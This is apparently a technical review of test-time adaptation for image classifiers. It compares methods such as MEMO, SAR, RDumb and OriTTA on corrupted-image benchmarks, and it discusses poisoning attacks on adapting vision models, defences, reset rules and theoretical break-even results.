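Another way to avoid lasting changes is to alter the photo and keep the classifier's weights frozen. DDA, a 2022 method, uses a diffusion model, a generative network trained on source images, to make each photo look more like the training data.

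The table compares these approaches on ImageNet-C at severity 5 and batch size one. Niu and colleagues measured the running times on the ResNet, using 50,000 images with Gaussian noise.

| Method | Weights after each input | ResNet-50, group norm (%) | ViT-Base (%) | Time for 50,000 images (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Unchanged | 30.6 | 29.9 | – |
| MEMO | Restored | 31.2 | 39.1 | 55,980 |
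| DDA | Unchanged | 35.1 | 36.1 | 146,220 |
| Tent | Kept | 21.5 | 47.7 | 110 |
| SAR | Kept | 34.5 | 56.3 | 115 |

MEMO took about 500 times as long as Tent and improved the ResNet's accuracy by only 0.6 points. MEMO's gain on the ordinary ResNet-50 comes mainly from mixing batch-norm statistics, which this ResNet doesn't have. TTT took 3,600 seconds in the same timing test.

The difference in time is probably smaller for single inputs. Niu and colleagues do not give the batch size for the timing test, but their default was 64, and processing images together is much faster. MEMO took about 1.1 seconds per image, 14 to 25 times as long as the single-input updates that Seto and colleagues timed, although the hardware may have differed.

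MEMO can be made faster by using fewer altered copies of each image. On an ordinary ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues measured 0.97 seconds per image with 64 copies and 0.10 seconds with four. Making and classifying 64 copies without updating the model took 0.77 seconds, because their software altered the copies one after another. On ImageNet-R, a few copies still provided much of the benefit.

Neither MEMO nor DDA meets the requirement of matching the frozen model on every stream. MEMO improved the transformer's accuracy on all 15 corruptions, but lowered the ResNet's from 19.8% to 17.1% on defocus blur and from 47.3% to 47.0% on frost. DDA raised the ResNet's accuracy on Gaussian noise from 18.0% to 42.4%, but lowered it on fog from 33.6% to 13.7%. Niu and colleagues attribute this to the diffusion model's training with noise, which did not prepare it well for other corruptions.

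These losses do not grow as the stream continues. When Niu and colleagues mixed all 15 corruptions in one stream, MEMO's average accuracy stayed at 31.2% on the ResNet and 39.1% on the transformer. Tent fell far below the frozen model on both networks. SAR, which keeps its updates from earlier images, did not collapse on this stream and reached 38.3% on the ResNet and 57.1% on the transformer. MEMO was therefore 18 points less accurate than SAR on the transformer.

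### Adapting without gradients

Computing gradients requires a device to store the intermediate results from each layer. It also fails on many quantized models, which store rounded weights to save memory. Several methods avoid gradients, but most still carry information from one input to the next.

FOA, a 2024 method, adds a few adjustable vectors to a vision transformer's input. It tries several candidate sets of vectors, scores the resulting predictions and features, and uses the best candidates to choose the next ones. A variant for single inputs collects several of them before each update, so it must still store some past inputs or their features.

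Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *ZOTTA*, estimate a gradient from the effects of small random changes to the weights. If L is the loss, θ the weights, c a small number and uᵢ a random direction, the estimate from k directions is

ĝ = (1/k) Σᵢ uᵢ [L(θ + cuᵢ) − L(θ − cuᵢ)] / (2c)

Suppose c is 0.01 and the loss is 0.82 after a change in one direction and 0.80 after the opposite change. The slope is (0.82 − 0.80)/(2 × 0.01) = 1, so the method moves the weights in the direction that gave the lower loss.

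The method uses a single slope to estimate the gradient for every trainable weight, so the estimate is very noisy. A vision transformer of this size has about 38,000 affine parameters, and a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only 1/√38,000 ≈ 0.005 with the true gradient. Zhang, Niu and colleagues found that the unmodified method's estimates had almost no similarity to ordinary gradients.

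ZOTTA reduces the noise by updating only the layers whose features clearly differ between ordinary and shifted images, and by replacing entropy with a smoother loss that brings the features closer to those of the source data. It needs 64 images of each type to choose the layers. The shifted images come from the start of the test stream, so a phone user would have to take dozens of photos in the rain before adaptation could begin.

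On ImageNet-C with batches of 64, ZOTTA was 66.6% accurate on a vision transformer, versus 62.4% for FOA, 62.7% for SAR and 55.5% for the frozen model. It used 825 megabytes of memory, while SAR used 5,166. On the group-norm ResNet, ZOTTA was slightly less accurate than SAR (44.9% versus 46.8%). These results do not show how well ZOTTA would work with one input per update, where each loss would depend on a single photo as well as on random directions.

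NEO, a 2025 method, needs neither gradients nor a search. It keeps a running average of the features that enter the last layer and subtracts this average from each new photo's features. The device stores the average but no photos. NEO still depends on earlier inputs, because the average over a single photo equals that photo's features, and subtracting it would leave zero.

### Attacks that need a shared batch

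If a model keeps its updates, earlier inputs affect later predictions. On a phone with its own copy of the model, those inputs are mostly the user's photos. On a server that adapts one model for many customers, one customer's inputs can change the predictions for everyone else. In test-time poisoning, someone submits inputs designed to make later predictions wrong.

Some attacks work only when the harmful inputs and the victim's input are in the same batch. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) studied methods that adapt to a batch before classifying it. The harmful inputs change the batch's normalization statistics, which alters the features of every other image in the batch. When 5% of a batch was harmful, more than 92% of attempts on ImageNet-C made the model give a targeted image the wrong label the attacker had chosen.

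This attack assumes an adversary who knows the model's current weights and can read the other inputs in the batch. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) assumes a weaker adversary, who knows only the original model and cannot see other people's inputs, the adapted weights or which adaptation method the service uses. The attack affects only images that carry a particular visual mark, and it succeeded about 90% of the time. Predictions for other images stayed close to normal, so an operator who monitored how often the model predicts each class might not notice the attack.

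Neither attack works when every input forms its own batch. Wu and colleagues exclude single-sample methods from their study because these make an independent prediction for each input. MEMO does this by restoring the weights each time, but if a model adapts to one input at a time and keeps the changes, its predictions depend on earlier inputs.

### Attacks through stored weights

Cong and colleagues tested whether harmful inputs could damage a model for later users. Their attacker knows which adaptation method the service uses and has data similar to the training set. The attacker cannot see the model's weights or predictions, or control when the harmful inputs arrive relative to genuine ones.

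Cong and colleagues tested four adaptation methods. Two of them process one image at a time: TTT with persistent updates, and DUA, which makes altered copies of each image and uses them to update a moving average of the batch-norm statistics. The researchers measured accuracy on 1,000 separate images that never shared a batch with the harmful ones, so any loss of accuracy came from the updates stored in the model.

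Ten harmful inputs lowered DUA's accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images from 76.2% to 41.8%. On CIFAR-10 images with severe glass blur, a ResNet-18 prepared for TTT was 61.9% accurate when frozen. When TTT updated the model, its accuracy fell to 30.9% after 50 harmful inputs and 27.0% after 100. Cong and colleagues found TTT the easiest of the four methods to attack and suggest this is because it updates the whole feature extractor, while the others change only the normalization layers.

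DUA's settings help explain why so few inputs did so much damage. The first image gets a weight of about 0.1 in the moving average, and the weight given to each later image gradually declines towards 0.005. After ten images, those images account for more than half of the weight in the stored statistics. This short warm-up is useful when the images are genuine, but it makes the start of deployment especially vulnerable.

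Adapting to genuine images beforehand gave only limited protection. TTT's accuracy on blurred images rose 8.5 points after it learned from 5,000 of them, but 100 harmful inputs then lowered TTT's accuracy by 22.6 points. A long period of good performance is therefore not evidence that the model is safe from attack.

Harmful inputs did less damage when genuine ones arrived between them. When half of 100 inputs were harmful, TTT's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 93.4% to 88.5%.

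The models could also recover from harmful inputs. DUA was 66.6% accurate on blurred images after 50 harmful inputs followed by 500 genuine ones, and 66.2% accurate after 500 harmful inputs followed by 500 genuine ones. When the 500 harmful inputs came after the 500 genuine ones, its accuracy was 44.4%. DUA recovers because its moving average reduces the share of all earlier inputs to at most 8% after 500 new ones (0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.08).

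Cong and colleagues found broadly similar recovery for all four methods, including Tent with batches of 200. But recovery may be harder if an attack causes a complete collapse, because entropy minimization then has almost no gradient. Recovery also doesn't help users who have already received wrong predictions.

A private model on a phone is less exposed, because an attacker would have to get harmful images into the user's own stream. This protection weakens if many phones combine their model updates. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) examines poisoning in such federated systems, where each device personalizes a model during use.

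### Which defences helped

Cong and colleagues tested four defences on TTT. Accuracy still fell when they reduced the number of colours, compressed the images as JPEGs, or randomly resized and padded them. Training the source model on harmful examples prevented further losses, but it lowered the model's ordinary accuracy and made each training epoch take about 13 times as long.

Changing the adaptation method was more successful. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024), Su, Li and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated the danger by giving attackers too much information. Their attacker knows the original weights and sees the predictions for the inputs it submits, but cannot see other people's inputs or the current weights. They tested several attacks on streams that moved from one corruption to the next without a reset.

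The table gives errors without an attack and under the most damaging attack tested, with the harmful inputs spread evenly through the stream. CoTTA and ROID use a slowly changing average of the model's weights, which limits the immediate effect of any one update.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C error (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) | ImageNet-C error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 43.8 | 46.2 | 82.1 |
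| Tent | 19.7 → 73.9 | 60.3 → 92.1 | 63.5 → 78.0 |
| EATA | 18.0 → 45.2 | 32.2 → 47.3 | – |
| SAR | 18.9 → 26.8 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 61.3 → 72.6 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 → 18.3 | 32.1 → 32.8 | 63.0 → 68.8 |
| ROID | 16.4 → 19.1 | 29.1 → 32.3 | 53.4 → 59.9 |

CoTTA and ROID did much better than the frozen model under every attack in the table. Tent, EATA and SAR each did worse than the frozen model on at least one benchmark. On ImageNet-C, all the adapted models had lower average errors than the frozen one, even under attack.

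Su and colleagues used minibatches, so harmful inputs could act through the current batch as well as through stored weights. The exact errors they report therefore do not carry over to batch size one. But weight averaging, filtering and learning from altered copies can all be used with single inputs.

To see which safeguards mattered, Su and colleagues added them one at a time to entropy minimization on CIFAR-10-C. One attack used inputs with uncertain predictions, and the other used confident but wrong ones:

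| Adaptation method | Error with uncertain inputs (%) | Error with confident inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimization | 73.9 | 54.1 |
| With an entropy threshold | 35.9 | 46.2 |
| With the threshold and altered copies | 20.1 | 24.0 |
| With the threshold, copies and weight averaging | 19.8 | 20.2 |

The entropy threshold halved the error from uncertain inputs but reduced the error from confident inputs much less, because the filter is designed to accept them. Requiring consistent predictions across altered copies of an input reduced both kinds of error. Adding weight averaging reduced the remaining error from confident inputs. Randomly restoring a small share of the source weights helped when used alone but added nothing to the other defenses combined.

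Resetting the model after each input completely prevents attacks through stored weights, because nothing from one input remains when the next arrives. An attacker can still alter a single image to fool the model, as they can with any frozen classifier, but the error affects only that image. Resetting only occasionally would still limit how long a harmful update lasts, while preserving some of what the model has learned.

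## Fixed class targets, memory and resets on long streams

A model that resets only occasionally needs a rule for when to reset. Users get wrong predictions if it resets too late, while an unnecessary reset discards useful adaptation that takes a long time to rebuild from single inputs. In Seto and colleagues' test on noisy images, entropy-based methods had gained almost nothing after 1,024 images, so an unnecessary reset could lose adaptation that took thousands of images to build.

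### SAR's entropy alarm

A collapsed model is almost certain of every prediction, so very low entropy can be a warning sign. SAR keeps a moving average e of the entropy of the inputs it learns from, measured at the disturbed weights:

e ← 0.9e + 0.1H_SA

When e falls below 0.2, SAR restores the source values of the affine parameters. An entropy of 0.2 corresponds to a probability of about 0.95 for the leading class if one other class has the rest.

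On class-ordered streams with batches of 64, this rule raised the vision transformer's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 54.5% to 58.2%. All of the gain came from the frost and snow corruptions, with accuracy on snow rising from 19.7% to 49.1%. With shuffled single inputs, the average rose from 55.7% to 56.4%, mostly because of frost.

The rule did not help SAR on the group-norm ResNet, although some of SAR's results there were poor. On the class-ordered stream, its accuracy on elastic distortion was 9.2% with or without the rule, about half the frozen model's. Niu and colleagues also added the rule to Tent, which raised the ResNet's average accuracy from 22.0% to 26.1%, still below the frozen model's 30.6%. On fog, Tent's accuracy rose only from 1.8% to 8.9%, compared with 33.6% for the frozen model.

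SAR's reset check can miss a collapse because a model can predict the same class for every input without giving it a probability near 1. If a model gives every photo a probability of 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for cat, it labels everything "dog", but its entropy stays at 0.61, which is too high to trigger a reset.

SAR can also reset when the model is working well. Its moving average of entropy mostly reflects the last ten or so accepted inputs. If the average starts at 1.0 and the user takes a burst of clear dog photos, each with an entropy of 0.05, it falls below the reset threshold of 0.2 after 18 photos, and SAR discards its adaptation because the photos were easy.

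### Resetting on a schedule

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) restores the source weights every 1,000 steps, which removes the need for an alarm. With batches of 64, it resets every 64,000 images. Between resets, it adapts with EATA's entropy weights and filters but without its Fisher penalty.

They also built a longer benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), because they suspected existing tests were too short to reveal some collapses. Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as a sequence of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. CCC applies two corruptions to every image and gradually strengthens one while weakening the other. They chose the strengths so that a frozen ResNet-50 stays about equally accurate throughout, which makes a decline in an adapting model easier to see.

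The table gives average accuracy for a batch-norm ResNet-50. The CCC results are for the medium difficulty level.

| Method | ImageNet-C sequence, 750,000 images (%) | CCC, 7.5 million images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 1.4 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 7.7 |
| EATA without the Fisher penalty | 43.8 | 1.1 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 35.4 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 38.9 |

Removing the Fisher penalty slightly improved EATA on the shorter sequence but made it fail almost completely on the longer one. RDumb uses the same loss as this failed version but adds resets, which account for the whole difference between the failed version's 1.1% and RDumb's 38.9%.

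Among the earlier methods that train the model's weights, only the full version of EATA had higher average accuracy than the frozen ResNet at every CCC difficulty level. Re-estimating the batch-norm statistics without training also outperformed the frozen ResNet at every level, but was less accurate than EATA. On a vision transformer, however, EATA's accuracy on medium CCC was 38.5%, compared with 42.0% for the frozen model and 50.2% for RDumb.

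A fixed schedule cannot respond to a collapse that starts soon after a reset. When Tent adapted the group-norm ResNet to severe noise, the model began to collapse after about 7,700 images. With a reset every 64,000 images, it would spend up to 88% of each interval collapsing or collapsed. RDumb's filters make an early collapse less likely, but its reset interval was chosen using other ImageNet corruptions, and a phone user's photos may need a different interval.

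The schedule also resets models that are working well. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) criticises RDumb because its accuracy drops sharply after each reset.

RDumb was less successful with single inputs. *The Batch Size Can Be One* tested it on a group-norm ResNet-50 that received all 15 corruptions in sequence, with each corruption's images in class order. RDumb reset 11 times per run and averaged 28.6% accuracy, compared with 7.6% for the same adaptation method without resets. A frozen model would still have done better.

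### Measuring distance from the source model

PeTTA, from Hoang and colleagues, tracks how far each class's features have moved from the source model and adapts more cautiously as this distance grows. The distance can reveal a problem before the predictions become certain, which SAR's alarm cannot do.

The distance a class has moved from its source position does not show whether it is merging with another class. If rain moves the features of dogs and cats by the same amount in the same direction, the classes stay as far apart as before, but if only the dog features move by that amount towards the cat features, the model may start to confuse the two. The measured position of a class can also become outdated when the class is absent from the stream, because the weights continue to change without new evidence about it.

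### Which weights to restore

Restoring the source weights discards everything the model has learned during adaptation, so some methods return to a more recent state. *StableSleep* (Arasu and Jahangiri, 2025) does this for a network that classifies sleep stages from brain signals. It keeps a moving average of the adapted batch-norm parameters and returns to it when it detects drift. Arasu and Jahangiri do not measure the effect of these resets separately from the method's other safeguards.

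A false alarm does less harm with this approach, but the saved weights may already be damaged. This happened to SAR in the long-stream tests of *The Batch Size Can Be One*. The published code creates a new copy of the method at each corruption, so SAR restored the weights from the start of that corruption rather than the source weights. On class-ordered images, SAR reset about 9,000 times per run and still averaged only 21.6% accuracy.

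### OriTTA's class axes

*The Batch Size Can Be One*, from October 2026, introduces OriTTA (Origin-recentered Test-Time Adaptation). OriTTA gives each class a fixed target position in feature space and trains the network to move features towards it. The targets come from the frozen last layer, so they stay the same even if the stream contains only dogs or the model starts making mistakes.

The last layer gives class c the logit w_c · z + b_c, where z is the image's feature vector. OriTTA subtracts the average weight vector w̄ from each w_c and scales the result to length 1:

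v_c = (w_c − w̄) / ‖w_c − w̄‖

This direction is the axis of class c. The average w̄ adds the same amount to every logit, so it doesn't affect which class ranks first. In the group-norm ResNet, w̄ makes up 81% of the length of a typical weight vector, so without the subtraction the axes of different classes would point in similar directions.

OriTTA then makes a synthetic prototype for each class without using any source images. It starts with an image of random noise and changes the pixels over 1,000 steps to make the frozen model as confident as possible in that class. The prototypes do not have to look realistic, because OriTTA mainly uses them to find where the features of confidently classified inputs lie.

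The axes also need a starting point. OriTTA chooses a new origin ω for the feature space by minimizing

Σ_c (v_c · z + β_c)² + (K/100)‖z − z̄‖²

over all positions z. Here K is the number of classes, z̄ is the average feature vector of the prototypes, and β_c is b_c minus the average bias, divided by ‖w_c − w̄‖. The sum on the left is smallest where all the classes have similar logits, and the other term keeps the origin near the prototypes.

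Suppose a network has two features, and the dog logit equals the first and the cat logit equals the second. If the dog prototype is at (11, 10) and the cat prototype is at (10, 11), their directions from (0, 0) are almost the same, with a cosine of 0.995. Recentring moves the origin to (10.5, 10.5), and from there the prototypes lie in opposite directions.

OriTTA also removes any part of a feature vector that has no effect on the differences between logits. In this example, that would completely remove the effect of rain that added 2 to both features. In the ResNet, this step removes 1,049 of the 2,048 feature dimensions. OriTTA places the target for class c on that class's axis, at ω + s·v_c, where s is the prototypes' median distance from ω after the same removal.

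### The cone test and the two losses

OriTTA does not use entropy to decide whether to learn from a photo. It checks how close the photo's features are to the axis of the predicted class. Let u be the photo's position relative to ω after the projection. Its distance along the axis of class c is t_c = u · v_c, and its distance from the axis is

d_c = √(‖u‖² − t_c²)

The features lie inside the class's cone if t_c is above 0.5 and d_c is below 0.11√r · t_c, where r is the number of dimensions that affect the differences between logits.

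With three classes whose axes are 120 degrees apart in a plane, r is 2. A photo 3 units along the dog axis and 0.4 away from it passes because the limit is 0.47, while one 1.5 units along the axis and 0.8 away fails because the limit is 0.23. The model may label both photos "dog", but OriTTA learns only from the first, which has clearer dog features.

With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the cone in the ResNet is very wide, about 74 degrees on each side of the axis. OriTTA therefore adds a stricter test, which accepts roughly the 20% of photos in each class's cone that are nearest to the target. The test starts only after 20 photos have fallen in that class's cone. ImageNet-C has 50 images per class for each corruption, so the test may affect little more than half of them.

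For each accepted photo, OriTTA reduces an angular loss:

L_ang = −ln [ exp(−d_c/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/τ) ]

Here c is the predicted class and τ = √s. In the three-class example with s = 4, moving the accepted photo onto the dog axis lowers the loss from 0.51 to 0.44.

Moving the photo out along the axis from 3 units to 6 would lower the loss to 0.14. As with entropy, the model could therefore reduce its loss by enlarging its features without separating the classes any better. OriTTA limits this with a radial loss, which penalizes features too far from ω, starting at 6.3 units in the example.

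These losses still rely on the model's own labels. If corruption makes a cat photo land near the dog axis, the photo can pass the cone test, and OriTTA will then move it closer to the dog target. A model that put every photo at the dog target would also have a low angular loss and no radial loss.

### One stored input per class

To counter this kind of collapse, OriTTA keeps a memory with one slot for each class. Each slot starts with that class's synthetic prototype. When the model labels a photo "dog" with an entropy below 0.4 ln K, the photo replaces whatever is in the dog slot. Entropy therefore affects what OriTTA stores, even though the cone test doesn't use it.

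Every 30 images, OriTTA takes up to 20 stored inputs in rotation and passes them through the current network. An alignment loss then pulls each one towards the target for its slot:

L_align = average over the chosen classes of (1/r)‖current position − target‖²

If the three-class model collapsed and placed every input at the dog target, the cat and fox inputs would each contribute 24 to the alignment loss, and the average would be 16. A model that placed all three correctly would have an alignment loss of zero. This loss therefore distinguishes a collapsed model from a good one, which entropy cannot do. The full loss is L_ang + L_align + 2L_rad, where L_rad is the radial loss.

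The alignment loss matters most when one class fills the stream for a long time. Removing it lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on ImageNet-C, where each class arrived as a block of 50 images, and by 1.4 points on CIFAR-100-C, with blocks of 100. On CIFAR-10-C, with blocks of 1,000, accuracy fell from 69.0% to 60.9%, and resets rose from 0.5 to 37.1 per run. The frequent resets made results more consistent between runs, but only because they kept the model close to its source weights.

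For a model with 1,000 classes, the memory may have to keep 1,000 of the user's photos, which privacy rules could forbid.

### The reset rule

Every 200 images, OriTTA classifies the whole memory with the current weights and finds the largest share of stored inputs that the model assigns to one class. For a healthy model this share should be about 1/K, because each slot represents a different class. If the share exceeds 25%, OriTTA restores the source weights and the synthetic prototypes. It waits at least 1,000 images between resets.

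If the model labels a burst of dog photos correctly, only the dog slot changes, so the burst does not trigger a reset. SAR² also keeps a memory of classes, but it stores old feature vectors, which can still look balanced after the model has collapsed. OriTTA stores images and classifies them again, so its check reflects the current weights.

The rule can still miss a severe failure. If 1,000 classes merged into four equal groups, the largest share would be exactly 25% and OriTTA would not reset, even though accuracy on a balanced stream could not exceed 0.4%. OriTTA's developers chose the threshold so that two merged classes would not trigger a reset on CIFAR-10, where each class makes up 10% of the memory. In ImageNet-C runs without resets, the largest share never exceeded 3.7%, so a much lower threshold might work there.

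To test the rule separately, they replaced SAR's alarm with it and kept SAR's loss and filter. On the class-ordered sequence of 15 corruptions, SAR's accuracy rose from 21.6% to 38.5%, with three resets per run. The modified version also restored the true source weights, so the new alarm may not account for the whole gain.

Elastic distortion gives a clearer comparison, since the model started it with fresh source weights. SAR's accuracy there was 13.9%, but its own reset rule never triggered. With OriTTA's rule, SAR reset once and reached 20.5%, slightly above the frozen model's 18.6%.

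SAR with the new rule also did better on the long stream than ordinary SAR did when reset before every corruption (35.9%). Adapting to one corruption can help with the next, so resetting at every change of corruption is not necessarily best.

### Long streams of single inputs

The main experiments in *The Batch Size Can Be One* used all 15 corruptions at severity 5, with one image per update. In one set, the experimenters reset the model before each corruption. In the other, the model went through the corruptions in a fixed order and received no signal when they changed, although SAR's and ReCAP's saved weights changed at those points. Each result averages ten runs with different image orders.

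The table gives accuracy for the group-norm ResNet-50. The figure for the frozen model comes from Niu and colleagues, who measured it on the same public network. DeYO, ReCAP and SaTeen are the entropy-based methods with more elaborate reliability tests.

| Method | Reset before each corruption, shuffled (%) | No outside reset, shuffled (%) | No outside reset, class-ordered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
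| Frozen model | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| Tent | 24.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| EATA | 38.2 | 27.3 | 7.6 |
| SAR | 35.9 | 12.7 | 21.6 |
| DeYO | 42.9 | 12.5 | 12.4 |
| ReCAP | 46.9 | 13.9 | 10.9 |
| SaTeen | 45.2 | 10.8 | 11.8 |
| OriTTA | 49.6 | 40.8 | 42.0 |

With outside resets, every adaptive method except Tent had a higher average than the frozen model. Without them, only OriTTA did.

The long streams start with three types of noise, and some methods did well at first because adapting to one type helped with the next. SAR reached 44.5% accuracy on impulse noise after adapting to the two earlier types, compared with 29.4% when it started from the source weights. The advantage ended when the stream switched to blur. SAR fell to 15.7% on defocus blur, below the frozen model's 19.8%, and to 1.2% by fog. ReCAP had the highest accuracy on the second and third types of noise but fell to 3.5% on glass blur.

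The EATA result probably understates what the complete method can do. *The Batch Size Can Be One* runs EATA without its Fisher penalty because its test setting has no clean images for calculating it. The paper justifies the omission by noting that both versions had similar accuracy in EATA's original experiments. In Press and colleagues' longer test, however, leaving out the penalty lowered accuracy from 35.4% to 1.1%.

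SAR may also have done worse because it restored damaged weights. In a separate long-stream test in *Adapt in the Wild*, SAR averaged a higher 27.4%, but this was still below the frozen model.

CoTTA was designed for changing streams, but its accuracy fell to about chance on every network when it received single inputs. The test used CoTTA's published settings, which were not adjusted for a batch size of one, so overly large update steps may have caused the failure.

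### Where OriTTA still loses accuracy

With a reset before each corruption, OriTTA beat the frozen ResNet on all 15 corruptions. Without outside resets, it was less accurate than the ResNet on brightness (63.1% versus 69.3%) when images were shuffled, and on both brightness and JPEG compression when they were in class order. OriTTA therefore does not meet the requirement of matching the frozen model on every stream.

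The loss on brightness matters because these images are the closest in the benchmark to ordinary photos, judging by the frozen model's accuracy. A user whose photos return to normal after a long period of bad weather might be better off with a frozen model. *The Batch Size Can Be One* does not test OriTTA on clean images at the end of a stream, so it does not show how well the model recovers.

OriTTA's reset rule cannot prevent this kind of gradual loss. On the long shuffled stream, it reset the model 5.2 times per run, or about once every 144,000 images. Accuracy on pixelated images was 33.1%, compared with 59.8% when the experimenters reset the model before that corruption. The model can therefore lose much of its accuracy while its predictions for the stored inputs remain too varied to trigger a reset.

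With a reset before each corruption, OriTTA was also two to three points behind the best competing methods on the three types of noise. Part of the reason may be its optimizer, Adam, which limits the effect of unusually large gradients. Replacing Adam with the simpler optimizer used by the other methods raised average accuracy from 49.0% to 50.9% on class-ordered images and improved all three noise results. But the variation between runs tripled, and accuracy on fog fell by two points. OriTTA uses Adam because it was more stable and worked on every network without retuning.

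The ablations suggest that the angular loss contributes more than the details of the geometry. Removing the angular loss lowered the ResNet's accuracy by 13.9 points, while removing the radial loss lowered it by 1.0 point. Leaving out the projection reduced accuracy by 2.6 points on ImageNet-C, and using the ordinary origin reduced it by 2.0 points on CIFAR-100-C.

OriTTA's advantage depends strongly on the network. On the vision transformer, it was only 0.4 to 1.3 points ahead of the next-best method in each of the four tests:

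| Stream | OriTTA (%) | Next-best method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reset before each corruption, shuffled | 65.6 | 65.0 (ReCAP) |
| Reset before each corruption, class-ordered | 66.2 | 65.0 (SaTeen) |
| No outside reset, shuffled | 62.9 | 61.6 (SaTeen) |
| No outside reset, class-ordered | 62.0 | 61.6 (SaTeen) |

Even Tent averaged 47.9% accuracy on the transformer's long shuffled stream, compared with 1.3% on the ResNet's. EATA was the main exception, with 9.1% on the long class-ordered stream. Choosing a network that tolerates adaptation may therefore improve stability as much as choosing OriTTA.

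OriTTA's lead was much larger on the CIFAR benchmarks. Without outside resets, it reached 58.8% accuracy on shuffled CIFAR-100-C, compared with 29.2% for the next-best method, EATA. OriTTA's developers chose almost all its constants using the ImageNet ResNet and kept them fixed for the other networks, so the CIFAR results are better evidence that it works without retuning.

*The Batch Size Can Be One* does not compare OriTTA with ZeroSiam or SAR². On the ResNet, with shuffled single inputs and a reset before each corruption, ZeroSiam averaged 51.8% and SAR² 53.8% in their own papers, against 49.6% for OriTTA. On the transformer, OriTTA's 65.6% falls between ZeroSiam's 63.9% and SAR²'s 67.4%. The comparison is only approximate, but the results for SAR, DeYO and ReCAP differ by less than two points between their original papers and *The Batch Size Can Be One*. OriTTA has stronger evidence than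 ZeroSiam or SAR² on long streams of single inputs, but a weaker case for being the most accurate method.

OriTTA is also slower than the simplest methods. On one modern graphics processor, it took 5.4 hours to process the 750,000 images, compared with 1.3 hours without adaptation, 2.8 for Tent and 12.0 for SAR. Its experiments cover only artificial corruptions, so its performance on drawings, unusual viewpoints or real rain is unknown.

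### Failures that averages hide

Ten runs showed that some methods were unstable, but were too few to show how often they failed. *The Batch Size Can Be One* therefore repeats the ResNet test a hundred times on each of the three corruptions where earlier methods varied most: fog, zoom blur and elastic distortion. Each run starts from the source weights and takes inputs one at a time in shuffled order. The table gives the results for fog, on which the frozen model is 33.6% accurate.

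| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Runs below 5% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 1.5 | 0.1 | 100 of 100 |
| DeYO | 21.0 | 25.2 | 66 of 100 |
| SaTeen | 23.6 | 27.7 | 62 of 100 |
| ReCAP | 39.2 | 25.4 | 33 of 100 |
| SAR | 33.2 | 2.2 | 0 of 100 |
| EATA | 46.2 | 2.1 | 0 of 100 |
| OriTTA | 59.0 | 0.2 | 0 of 100 |

The failed runs of DeYO, SaTeen and ReCAP were between 0% and 5% accurate, so their remaining runs must have averaged between 52% and 62%, close to OriTTA's result. The overall average for each method therefore doesn't describe a typical run. ReCAP's 39.2% average is above the frozen model's accuracy, but about one user in three would have got a model that recognised almost nothing in fog.

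At ReCAP's failure rate, the usual three runs would have a 30% chance of having no failures (0.67³). Even when a failure occurs, averaging over corruptions makes it look minor. If accuracy on fog falls from 58% to 1%, the average over all 15 corruptions falls by only 3.8 points.

A small standard deviation is not enough to show that a method is safe either. Tent had the smallest one in the table because it failed every time. SAR was also consistent, but it did no better than the frozen model on fog.

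OriTTA's hundred successful runs are much stronger evidence than three would be, but they do not rule out rare failures. A method that fails in 3% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of no failures in a hundred (0.97¹⁰⁰). The three corruptions were also those on which the other methods were least stable, and every run began with fresh source weights. OriTTA's results varied most on the pixelated images near the end of the long shuffled stream, where the standard deviation over ten runs was 13.6 points. Its average accuracy there was only 4.7 points above the frozen model's, so adapting probably lowered accuracy in some of those runs.

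## What theory says about learning from unlabelled inputs

Experiments show how often a method failed on the streams tested, while a proof holds for every stream that meets its assumptions. A phone user's photos, for example, may not meet them. Recent proofs cover when an update is worth making and how many inputs a model needs to recover from a shift. Others support alarms with a known limit on false ones.

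### Keeping or moving a threshold

*When Is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable from Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) studies a classifier simple enough to solve exactly. Each input is one number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ for dogs and −μ for cats. Both distributions have standard deviation σ, and the two classes are equally common. The source model labels an input "dog" if it is above 0, which is the best threshold. A shift then adds Δ to every input.

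The model can keep its threshold at 0 or move it to the mean of n unlabelled inputs, which is a simple form of re-estimating normalization statistics. Moving cancels the shift but introduces noise, because the mean depends on which inputs happen to arrive. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, the error with the old threshold is

½[Φ((Δ − μ)/σ) + Φ(−(Δ + μ)/σ)]

The error on a new input after moving the threshold is

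2⁻ⁿ Σₖ (n choose k) Φ([μ(2k − n)/n − μ] / [σ√(1 + 1/n)])

where k is the number of dogs among the n inputs. This error doesn't depend on Δ, because the threshold moves along with the data.

Suppose μ = 2, σ = 1 and the model has seen one input. Without a shift, the old threshold gives an error of 2.3%. If the model moves its threshold to that input and the input is a dog, the new threshold is on average at the centre of the dogs, so half of later dogs fall below it. Almost all later cats are still on the correct side. The reverse happens if the input is a cat, so the error rises to 25.1%.

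Moving the threshold therefore helps only if the shift would cause an even larger error, which requires Δ to exceed about 2.0. A shift of that size puts the centre of the cat class at the old threshold.

Jhawar and Wang prove that every n has exactly one break-even shift. Below it the model should keep its threshold, and above it the model should move. For large n, the break-even shift is approximately √(μ² + σ²)/√n, which is √5/√n in this example:

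| Inputs in the mean | Error after moving (%) | Exact break-even shift | √5/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1 | 2.01 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 64 | 2.7 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

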